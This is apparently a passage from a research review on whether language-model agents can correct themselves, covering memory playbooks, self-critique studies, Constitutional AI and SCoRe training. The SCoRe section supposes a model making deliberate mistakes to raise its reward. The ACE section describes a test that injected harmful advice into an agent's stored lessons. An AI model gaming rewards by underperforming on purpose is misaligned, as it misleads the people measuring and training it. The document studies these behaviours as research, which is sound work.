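Voyager's approach lets the agent run a stored function as a single action instead of having to interpret advice. LearnAct, described in *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), goes further and keeps revising its functions when they fail. Zhao and colleagues trained several systems on three tasks of each type in ALFWorld and tested them on others. They had to adapt Reflexion so that it wrote general advice instead of notes about a particular room. With GPT-4, a basic agent completed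 53.7 per cent of the test tasks, their version of Voyager 58.0 and LearnAct 72.2. The adapted Reflexion reached only 54.7, so much of Reflexion's original benefit apparently came from repeating the same task.

For each new task, ReasoningBank converts the task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar past tasks, and adds their lessons to the model's instructions. When the attempt ends, a model judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. ReasoningBank then extracts a strategy from a success or a warning from a failure, and stores it with the other lessons. In one of Ouyang and colleagues' examples, a lesson about finding a user's information on a website began as advice to look for navigation links. Later versions added advice to check identifiers, use search filters and compare the results with the task's requirements.

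Dynamic Cheatsheet has the model rewrite all its notes at once, which can erase most of their content. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this "context collapse". In one run they examined, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved with no notes.

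ACE avoids such rewrites by dividing the work among three roles. The generator attempts a task and marks which playbook entries helped or misled it. The reflector studies the attempt and extracts lessons. The curator turns them into a few new entries, and ordinary code, not a language model, merges these into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the generator marked it helpful or harmful. A later step removes near-duplicates. In a test on AppWorld, ACE raised the average score by 17.0 points with these small updates, but by only 3.6 without them.

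*RefCon* (2026) notes that ACE puts all its stored lessons into the context, whereas ReasoningBank selects only some of its own. In the formula, every lesson in ACE has a retrieval probability of one, so the model has to decide which ones are relevant.

### How large the gains are

The developers of these systems report gains. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7 to 53.9 per cent and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7 to 46.3 per cent. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 54.0 to 57.4 per cent.

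ACE's main results come from AppWorld. A basic agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4 across two sets of tasks and two measures of completion. With a playbook built from training tasks, it averaged 59.4 when the reflector was given correct solutions and 57.2 when it was given only the results of running the code. GPT-5.1, a newer model, scored 65.8 on the easier set when it kept updating its playbook during the test, up from 54.2.

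Other researchers have found smaller and less consistent effects. In *Metis* (2026), ACE raised the AppWorld score from 51.8 to 53.6 in one comparison and from 54.8 to 57.7 in another. *ACCORD* lists 21.8 per cent for ACE with GPT-5-mini, far below the basic agent's 63.7, but only as a reference point. A difference that large suggests a problem with the setup as much as with the method.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*. They tested ACE and two other methods that write lessons or prompts from past attempts, using five kinds of task and three small models of about 8 billion parameters each. The baselines were an instruction to reason step by step and a prompt with three worked examples. The best of the three methods significantly beat the better baseline in only 5 of 15 combinations of model and task. On AppWorld, ACE scored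 18.9 against 21.6 for step-by-step reasoning with one model, 26.1 against 25.2 with another, and 30.6 against 26.4 with the third.

Model size does not seem to be the whole explanation, although small models may write poor lessons. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the other two methods on models with up to 235 billion parameters and still found inconsistent gains. The methods worked better when a model's failures were similar. One set of questions always asked which name came between two others in a list, so a single lesson could address most mistakes. When failures had many causes, the models had trouble finding a common principle.

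Some of the gains came from learning how to present an answer. One model often answered correctly but added so much detail that the automatic marker rejected the answer. The resulting lesson was to answer only the question asked. This change is useful, but it does not make the model better at finding the answer. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues used another model to extract the final answers, the gains shrank substantially.

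Successors to ACE change what the system stores or how it writes its lessons. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also revises the procedure for building the context, and it reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts. *Memento-Skills* stores folders of instructions and programs, and rewrites the folder that seems most responsible for a failure. Compared with a version that did not revise its skills, it was 13.7 percentage points more accurate on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and 20.8 points more accurate on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The relative gains imply that the version without revision scored about 52 and 18 per cent.

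A better model can matter more than a good playbook. On AppWorld's easier set, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 76.2 per cent of tasks with an ACE playbook, while *ACCORD* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 88.1 per cent with a basic agent and no stored lessons.

### Which systems revise a policy

Self-Refine produces only patches because it has no memory. Reflexion is harder to classify. Its memory changes how the agent approaches the next trial, so the agent revises its strategy within a task. But for someone who gives the agent a different task each day, the result is still a patch, because notes about one room or program don't affect how the agent handles others.

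Voyager, ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank, ACE and Memento-Skills are all designed to revise an agent's strategy. They keep what they store and use it on other tasks. Whether a particular lesson changes the strategy depends on whether it is retrieved and how the model responds to it, so the number of entries in a playbook does not show how many changes in strategy it has produced.

*Meta Context Engineering* revises both its lessons and how it produces them. This resembles learning how to learn, but the agent still pursues the same goals, so it also counts as strategy revision.

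None of these systems is designed to revise a goal. The Reflexion agent can change its plan for finding a lamp, but not the rule that ends a trial after 30 actions. ACE can rewrite its playbook, but not AppWorld's criteria for completing a task. The systems resemble Ashby's homeostat in this respect, though they have the advantage of trying to work out what went wrong.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

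That advantage depends on a correct diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues describe two failures in ALFWorld that both began with a closed cabinet. LearnAct had written a function that went to a piece of furniture and took an object from it, but the function failed at the cabinet because it never opened the door. The model then changed the function so that it tried to open everything, including desks, except shelves and countertops. A good repair would have checked whether the furniture was closed.

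In the other case, a Reflexion agent saw a closed cabinet and did not open it. It then wrote that it should make sure furniture is open or accessible before interacting with it. Zhao and colleagues call this advice misleading. An agent could easily take it as a reason to avoid closed cabinets, when it should have opened this one.

Both systems detected their failures but misidentified the causes. LearnAct performed best after about two rounds of revision, and further rounds made it worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to lessons that fitted particular training tasks too closely and got the general rules wrong. This is close to what Levitt and March called superstitious learning. Saving such a lesson can do more damage than a bad patch, because the lesson also affects later tasks. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a single bad entry can contaminate an agent's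 memory for many steps.

Defenders of written lessons reply that a system can tolerate some bad ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this on FiNER, a task of labelling terms in financial documents. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7 per cent without a playbook and 78.3 with ACE. When they replaced the reflector with a weaker model, the score was still 76.6. When they instructed a reflector to add harmful advice at every fifth step, the score was 76.1. It fell below 70.7 only when the reflector added harmful advice at every step.

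Ouyang and colleagues make a similar point about ReasoningBank. On shopping tasks, the model that judged whether the agent had succeeded was right only 72.7 per cent of the time. When they simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent, the agent's success rate changed little. But they tested the effect of wrong verdicts, and in both cabinet cases the verdict was right and the explanation was wrong.

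Another reply is to test a lesson before keeping it. LearnAct generates four revisions at each step and keeps the one that works best on the training tasks. Without this selection, its ALFWorld score with GPT-4 fell from 72.2 to 62.4. *Memento-Skills* runs each revised skill on a new test case and restores the old version if the test fails. These checks can catch a revision that makes things worse, but only if the test cases expose the problem. If none of LearnAct's three training tasks involves taking something from a desk, the faulty repair will pass. *Memento-Skills* generates its test cases automatically, so a model that has misunderstood a failure may also write a test that misses the mistake.

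The ACE experiment has a similar limitation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues added bad advice to a process that otherwise let the reflector check its conclusions against the correct labels. When they removed the labels, a playbook built from training examples raised the FiNER score only from 70.7 to 71.1. When the system updated its playbook during the test without labels, the score fell to 67.3, although nobody had told the reflector to give harmful advice.

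## The view that self-critique only patches answers unless evidence comes from outside

ACE lowered a model's score when it updated its playbook without access to correct labels, as many researchers would have expected. They think language models judge their own work poorly, so a critique is only as reliable as the outside evidence it uses, such as a failed test or a correct answer. Without such evidence, a model can still patch its answer, but there is little reason to expect the new answer to be better, or to trust a lesson based on the change.

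In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer in the first place. The same weights produce the answer and the critique, and the context for the critique adds only the answer and a request to review it, with no new facts about the task. Suppose the coding agent calls a library function that doesn't exist. If the name fits everything the model learned in training, it will fit just as well when the model rereads the code. Running the code would produce an error message showing that the function doesn't exist.

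Huang and colleagues also thought that asking a model to review its answer can make the answer worse. If the first prompt is good, the first answer should already be about the best the model can give. The request for review adds no useful information but still influences the second answer. For example, a model asked to find mistakes may change a correct answer.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

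The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. It takes some searching to find two primes whose product is 8,633, but anyone given 89 and 97 can multiply them to check. A proposed answer makes a new calculation possible without adding new facts. Models also make random slips, and a second reading may catch one even if it can't supply missing knowledge.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested this reply in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), using Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. Each problem is a list of conditions such as "x1 is true or x15 is false", and the solver has to make each variable true or false so that every condition is met. One of their examples has 19 variables and 40 conditions. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the conditions in turn.

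Each model proposed a solution, then got it back with instructions to check the conditions one by one. Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6 to 65.0 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6 to 93.6. The other three models improved too, and on average revision removed about two-thirds of the errors. Revision turned a correct solution into a wrong one in at most 2.1 per cent of the problems. The models had no outside information about which solutions were wrong, so the strictest version of the argument is false.

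An easy check helps only if the model carries it out properly. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and checking an answer takes one short calculation. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, applied one round of Self-Refine to this game. GPT-4o improved from 17.4 to 33.7 per cent and o3-mini stayed at 86.7, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 38.8 to 25.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 84.7 to 52.0. These results may differ from those on SAT because Stav and colleagues told the models exactly how to check, while in Self-Refine the model writes its own feedback.

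Finding a mistake is also a different skill from repairing it. Tyen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could correct a reasoning error when told where it was, but could not find it themselves. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, cites this as one reason self-correction is difficult.

### When a second pass helps

Whether revision pays off depends on how many wrong answers it repairs and how many right answers it spoils. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy after revision is:

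`A′ = A(1 − h) + (1 − A)c`

If a model answers 1,000 questions with A = 0.80, c = 0.20 and h = 0.06, it starts with 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones. Self-critique then spoils 48 of the right answers and repairs 40 of the wrong ones, leaving 792 right. Accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points, although the model is more than three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

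Revision helps when (1 − A)c is greater than Ah, that is, when c/h is greater than A/(1 − A). In the example, right answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so c has to be more than four times h. A model with the same c and h but a first accuracy of 50 per cent would improve to 57 per cent. The break-even point is a first accuracy of c/(c + h), here about 77 per cent. If the two rates stayed the same from round to round, repeated revision would move the accuracy of any model with these rates towards 77 per cent, even if that meant lowering it.

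The same counts matter for an agent that stores lessons. If it wrote a lesson each time it changed a right answer to a wrong one or corrected a wrong one, 48 of the 88 lessons would advise against something that had worked.

Zhang, at Nokia Bell Labs, used an equivalent formula to study 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and questions about whether a correlation implies a cause (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

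Results from Zhang and from the two studies above show how differently the rates can combine:

| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Revised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (Zhang) | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K (Zhang) | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 92.2% |
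| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 75.6% | 73.7% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam (Stav and colleagues) | 11.0% | 12.4% | 77.3% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Game of 24 (Wan and colleagues) | 38.8% | 18.3% | 63.2% | 25.5% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but it gained 26 points while the larger one lost a point, because the smaller one started with so few right answers.

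Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam after revising its answers. Only 23 per cent of its originally right answers were still right, and 12 per cent of its originally wrong answers had become right. The second answer depended so little on the first that the model was close to guessing again rather than correcting itself.

A developer can lower h by telling the model to keep its answer unless it finds a definite contradiction. When Zhang gave OLMo-3-7B one such instruction on GSM8K, the model neither spoiled nor repaired any answers. Wording can also raise h. In a comparison of five instructions on BoolQ, all five lowered average accuracy across 11 models. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while stronger encouragement to switch led models to spoil more answers than they repaired.

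Zhang also trained small classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while revising only when the classifier predicted a benefit raised accuracy to 86.0. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, and other classifiers missed large gains. Zhang trained the classifiers on questions with known answers, so the method still uses outside evidence, but at an earlier stage.

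### What inflated the early gains

Reports from 2023 that models could correct their own reasoning often depended on access to the correct answers. In the experiments that Huang and colleagues re-examined, including some from Reflexion, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising once they matched. The model therefore couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one, so h was zero and accuracy couldn't fall.

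Huang and colleagues tested the same kind of revision with and without this help. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and task | First answer | Revised, stopping at the correct answer | Revised twice without correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
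| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 did especially badly on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often seem relevant to the question, and asking the model to review its answer can push it towards one of them. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy on both tasks. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on these two models, and none made the reviewed answers more accurate than the first ones.

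They had two further objections to the earlier studies. One was that revision takes several calls to the model, so a fair comparison should allow the same number of calls without critique. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers for two rounds scored 83.0 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent for a single answer. But the debate produced nine responses, and a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2 per cent.

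The other objection was that a weak first prompt can make revision look good. On a writing task with strict requirements, Self-Refine's developers had reported that revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 per cent, but their feedback prompt explained the task more fully than their first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller explanation into the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8 per cent, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1 per cent.

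Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, separated the effect of judging an answer right or wrong from the effect of criticising it. They tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, graph-colouring puzzles and planning problems. Its scores collapsed when it judged its own answers and rose substantially when a reliable external program judged them. Most of this gain remained when the model was only told to try again after each failure, so the detailed criticism contributed little.

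A survey by Kamoi and colleagues in the same year found similar problems across the field. As Stav and colleagues summarize it, researchers had often overstated how well self-correction works by using impractical setups or unfair comparisons.

### Reflection that repeats the same fault

Most of these tasks have one right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) used a task with many acceptable answers but strict rules. They asked models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In one well-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new item needed a tempting wrong answer, a single correct answer, clear wording and simple mathematics, and could not copy a published test item.

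Eight models took part: GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Claude 3.7 from Anthropic, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, and DeepSeek's reasoning model. Each completed eight sessions, for a total of 64. In half the sessions the model had to invent four items, and in the other half it had to find four existing trick questions that were not already in the test.

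Three language models judged every item, and an item failed if any of them found it broke a rule. The model that wrote the failed items then explained what had gone wrong and wrote advice for itself in three forms: keywords, an explanation and step-by-step instructions. It made a new attempt with each form, and another with only a request to replace the failed items.

The average share of valid items rose from 23 to 44 per cent. It rose from 17 to 28 per cent when the models had to invent items, and from 29 to 60 per cent when they had to find them. But the models kept their valid items and replaced only those the judges had rejected, so the share could not have fallen.

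A second attempt can also succeed without any reflection. On average, about 27 per cent of the failed items became valid, not much more than the 23 per cent success rate of first attempts. Second attempts succeeded less often than first attempts when the task was to invent items (about 13 per cent), but clearly more often when it was to find them (about 44 per cent).

Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85.4 per cent had the same kind of fault as the first attempt. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce 74.7 per cent, because a few kinds of fault account for most failures. The repeat rate was 88.8 per cent after plain retries and between 83.6 and 84.7 per cent after the three kinds of written advice, but these differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

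In one session, o4-mini proposed a riddle about the exponential growth of lily pads. Its reasoning cited the rule against copying test items but wrongly stated that this riddle, one of the standard items, was not in the test. Its second attempt repeated both the riddle and the justification. In Argyris and Schön's terms, the rule was in the model's espoused theory but not in its theory-in-use, and embarrassment is very unlikely to explain the gap.

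Of the kinds of reflection tested, explanations increased the number of valid items most on average, but their advantage was not significant in six of the eight models. Keywords and instructions did no better than plain retries. Weatherhead and colleagues had adapted a 2024 experiment by Renze and Guven, who found clearer benefits from more detailed reflection on questions with a single right answer. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that such questions narrow the range of possible answers enough for reflection to be useful.

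Their own experiment covers only one unusual task, and its judges were fallible. Two graduate students checked a fifth of the items, and their agreement with the judges was moderate (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, two later studies also suggest that a plausible critique may do little. In *ReBeCA*, Yan, Qu and colleagues (2026) analysed Self-Refine in Qwen3 models and found that only a few features of the critiques, such as clarity and specificity, affected the final result, and that combining them brought no extra benefit. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, found that a model's explanation of its error can fail to match its accuracy and confidence in other sessions.

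### Studies that find gains

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, compares 11 correction methods on commonsense, mathematics and programming questions. The models range from GPT-3.5 and small Llama and Qwen models to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Averaged across models, Self-Refine beat a single answer by 1.1 to 22.1 points on all six question sets where they tried it. Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions about its own answer and answers them separately, improved the score on six of seven sets.

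When Stav and colleagues combined the results of all five models, revision improved scores on SAT and every other benchmark, including word games. The models were Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model (3 Pro on some tasks and 2.5 Pro on others).

Differences between tasks explain part of the conflict with Huang and colleagues. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it was to check answers to 23 kinds of question from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning benchmark. The average gain from revision had a correlation of 0.65 with this rating and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning required. Revision raised scores by 16.2 points on logic puzzles in which the solver works out who lives in which house, but lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations, which require little reasoning and are hard to check.

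Self-critique can also hurt when several answers are reasonable. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should point to some words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced about 99 per cent of its clues during revision, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Outside evidence explains another part of the conflict. When Tie and colleagues tested Reflexion on six CorrectBench sets, it lowered the average score on five of them by 10 to 19 points without external tools, but raised it on all six by 2 to 8 points with tools. They also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones. It repaired 40.8 per cent and spoiled 7.5 per cent with Chain-of-Verification, compared with 47.1 per cent and 4.5 per cent with RARR, which searches the web for evidence. However, the answers in this test came from several models, so Claude was partly correcting other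 models' mistakes.

The remaining differences depend largely on the first answer. CorrectBench's largest gains are on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where single answers averaged only 18.6 per cent. GPQA normally offers four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent if Tie and colleagues kept the options. Such a low average suggests that the models often failed to give an answer in the required form, which a second pass can fix without improving the reasoning.

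Self-Refine also had an advantage in its prompts. In the mathematics example that Tie and colleagues reproduce, its first prompt contains nine worked examples and an instruction to write a Python program, while the prompt for a single answer only specifies the format. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning without critique gained 5.5 points, about the same as Self-Refine (5.3) and Chain-of-Verification (5.8). On MATH, a harder set, step-by-step reasoning did not help but Self-Refine gained 6.7 points, so the step-by-step instruction alone does not account for all of the gains.

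In one of Tie and colleagues' examples, the critique failed to catch that the model was solving the wrong problem. The question asked for the degree of a polynomial, but in one of its attempts Self-Refine produced a program that added up the cars in a car park. The model reviewed the program, found that it counted the cars correctly and left it unchanged. The final answer was 5 instead of 4.

Stav and colleagues' prompts raise a similar problem. On the open-answer questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where all five models improved, they first told the model to be a "precise short-answer engine", then allowed it to think step by step when revising. On Humanity's Last Exam, they asked for step-by-step reasoning in both prompts, and only two of the five models improved significantly. They kept new information about the task out of the revision prompts, but they did not compare revision with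 a vote among several fresh answers.

Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K may have a similar cause. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4 per cent in that experiment, but Tie and colleagues measured 81.6 per cent for the same model on a sample of the same problems. The model should therefore be able to score above 17.4 per cent without a critique.

Wan and colleagues' own method, Self-Thought, is harder to reconcile with this view. The model restates the problem in general terms, listing the variables, the constraints and the type of problem, then uses this description to write a new answer instead of criticizing the old one. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 38.8 to 87.8 per cent on the Game of 24 and from 55 to 100 per cent on sorting words. Its average across five tasks rose from 30 to 54 per cent, whereas Self-Refine lowered it to 25.

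These results count against the view that a second pass always needs outside evidence, because none was used. They are weaker evidence for self-critique, because the improvement may come from thinking more carefully about the problem, regardless of the first answer. Huang and colleagues' objection about weak first prompts also applies here. Researchers could test it by having the model write the same description before its first answer and checking whether a later revision still adds anything. The gains were also much smaller for stronger models, at 5 points for o3-mini and 3 for DeepSeek-R1.

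### When the correct answer is not enough

If models fail to correct themselves only because they lack outside evidence, supplying it should solve the problem. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested this with eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Phi, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The models answered questions about mathematics, logic and sport. After each wrong answer, the model saw the correct answer beside its own reasoning and wrote a short hint meant to help without revealing the answer. It then retried the question with the hint.

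Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. Simply telling a model that its answer was wrong and asking again raised accuracy by about 2.5 points. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan did not run this comparison for every model and task, however. Many of the hints were vague or illogical, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan conclude, for small models only, that a model that can't find its mistake when shown the correct answer is unlikely to find it without that answer. This is plausible, but writing a hint that explains a mistake without revealing the answer may be harder than noticing the mistake. Some of the runs also limited the model to 256 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning.

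Outside evidence can therefore help in two ways. A verdict shows which answers to leave alone, which reduces h. To raise c, a model usually needs to know what went wrong and be able to use that information. The models in Weatherhead and colleagues' experiment knew that their items had failed and still repeated the same faults. A coding agent is in a similar position if it learns only that a test failed. If it also sees the slow line of code and its running time, it has something specific to change.

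### Stronger models

Most of these experiments used models that are no longer among the strongest. Huang and colleagues used models from 2023, Weatherhead and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and Zhang's 29 models include no commercial frontier models. Stav and colleagues warn that the patterns they observed may change in later generations of models.

A stronger model starts with more right answers that revision can spoil and fewer errors that it can repair. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired more than a quarter of its errors and spoiled only one right answer in 40, yet it still ended with four fewer right answers. A stronger model's errors may also be harder to fix. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Li (2026) found that weaker models repaired a larger share of their own errors because stronger models made deeper ones.

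But stronger models may also spoil fewer correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro solved 97 per cent of the SAT problems at the first attempt and all of them after revision. On the open-answer questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, it rose from 80.9 to 82.3 per cent, repairing 1.8 per cent of all answers and spoiling 0.4 per cent. Tie and colleagues found that most extra correction methods added little to DeepSeek-V3, and they attribute this to the checking it had already learned to do while answering. Developers can train a model to repair more answers and spoil fewer, but this changes its weights.

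## The view that lasting revision requires changing the model or the agent's code

An agent can fail to apply a stored lesson, so some researchers conclude that a lasting revision has to change the model or the agent's code. One group trains the model on the results of its own self-critique, which changes its weights. Another has the agent rewrite its scaffold's code.

The weights affect every word the model writes. Code also takes effect whether or not the model follows an instruction. If the coding agent's scaffold times every new function on a large file, the slow function will fail that check even if the model doesn't apply a lesson about running time. But a scaffold's code includes prompts, and rewriting a prompt only changes the text the model reads. Editing the code therefore guarantees a change only where it alters what the program itself does.

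### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave an early example of the training approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without having people label thousands of them. They started with a model that earlier training had made helpful, even with harmful requests. For example, it recommended an app to someone who asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi.

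The next instruction told the model to identify how its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model wrote that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It then rewrote the answer to advise against the hacking. Bai and colleagues collected four such revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, and drew one of 16 written principles at random to guide each critique.

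Up to this point the model had only revised individual answers, and it would have recommended the app again the next day. Bai and colleagues made the change last by training a second model, which had so far learned only to predict text, on the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones. This model could give the revised kind of answer immediately, without a critique in its context.

A further stage used reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes outputs with high scores more likely. The new model wrote pairs of answers, and a model chose the less harmful one in each pair according to a principle. These choices helped train a scoring model, which supplied the scores for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers judged the final chatbots less harmful than chatbots trained on people's judgements of harm.

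The critiques may have contributed little. In small models, revisions that followed a critique were less harmful than revisions written without one, but in large models the difference was barely noticeable. Bai and colleagues found that the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although its revisions were generally an improvement. They kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. An inaccurate critique does less damage here than an inaccurate stored lesson, because the model is trained only on the revised answer.

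Training can still make a mistake lasting. After too much reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues' chatbot became overly harsh, or told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most harmful prompts. Deleting an entry from a playbook can't remove a habit like this. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreactions, which seemed to help.

The final chatbot has one more standard of success than the purely helpful model, so this is one of the clearer examples of a revised goal. But Bai and colleagues chose that standard by writing the principles themselves, in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and the model only applied them in its critiques. The researchers' role resembles that of the person who changes the setting on Ashby's thermostat.

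### Why imitating corrections fails

Constitutional AI trains a model to give the revised answer straight away. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind instead tried to train a model to revise well, because prompting a model to revise without this training often makes its answers worse. In their method, SCoRe, the model answers a question, receives an instruction to fix any errors, and answers again. The model isn't told whether its first answer was right, but an automatic checker scores both answers during training.

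The obvious method is to collect examples of good corrections and train the model to imitate them. Kumar and colleagues tried several versions of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH problems. The table's last two columns give shares of all problems, not of the wrong or right answers.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
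| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

After training on its own successful corrections, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Kumar and colleagues infer that it had not clearly learned when to change an answer. Training it on wrong answers paired with right ones greatly reduced these harmful changes but barely increased the number of wrong answers it corrected. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged reduced the harmful changes further with both training methods, but with one of them the model stopped correcting anything.

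Kumar and colleagues identified two causes of these poor results. One is that the examples contain mistakes the model made before training. Training changes which mistakes the model makes, so practice on the old ones doesn't prepare it for the new ones. In their tests, a trained model became better at correcting a fixed set of first answers but worse at correcting its own new answers.

The other cause is that a model can score well in training without learning to correct anything, by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts solves the problem of outdated mistakes, but Kumar and colleagues found that it still led to this behaviour.

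### How SCoRe rewards a correction

SCoRe therefore trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model earns reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. Since it can't improve the first answer, it has to learn to do something useful with the second. In the next stage both answers earn reward, and the second also earns a bonus:

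`bonus = α × (second score − first score)`

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and α, which multiplies the change in score from the first answer to the second, should ideally be greater than 1. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, two right answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one earns 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. A right second answer therefore earns 3 more than a wrong one whatever the first answer was, which gives the model an equally strong incentive to correct errors and to keep right answers.

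This scheme rewards a model most for getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it, so a model could in principle increase its reward by making deliberate mistakes. The results on MATH show no sign of this, since the share of correct first answers rose from 52.6 to 60.0 per cent.

In the terms of the previous section, training raised c, the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, from about 10 to 14.5 per cent. It lowered h, the share of right answers that the model makes wrong, from 30 to about 2 per cent. So the model mainly learned when to leave an answer unchanged. The break-even point, the first-answer accuracy above which revision does more harm than good, rose from about 24 to about 86 per cent.

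Kumar and colleagues report that training with SCoRe raised the accuracy of a model's second answers by 23 points, but about half of this gain offsets the harm that revision did before training. The trained model's second answers were 11.8 points more accurate than the untrained model's first answers, with 7.4 points coming from better first answers and 4.4 from correction. Correction helped more on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. It raised accuracy from 52.4 to 64.6 per cent for a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained on other programming problems.

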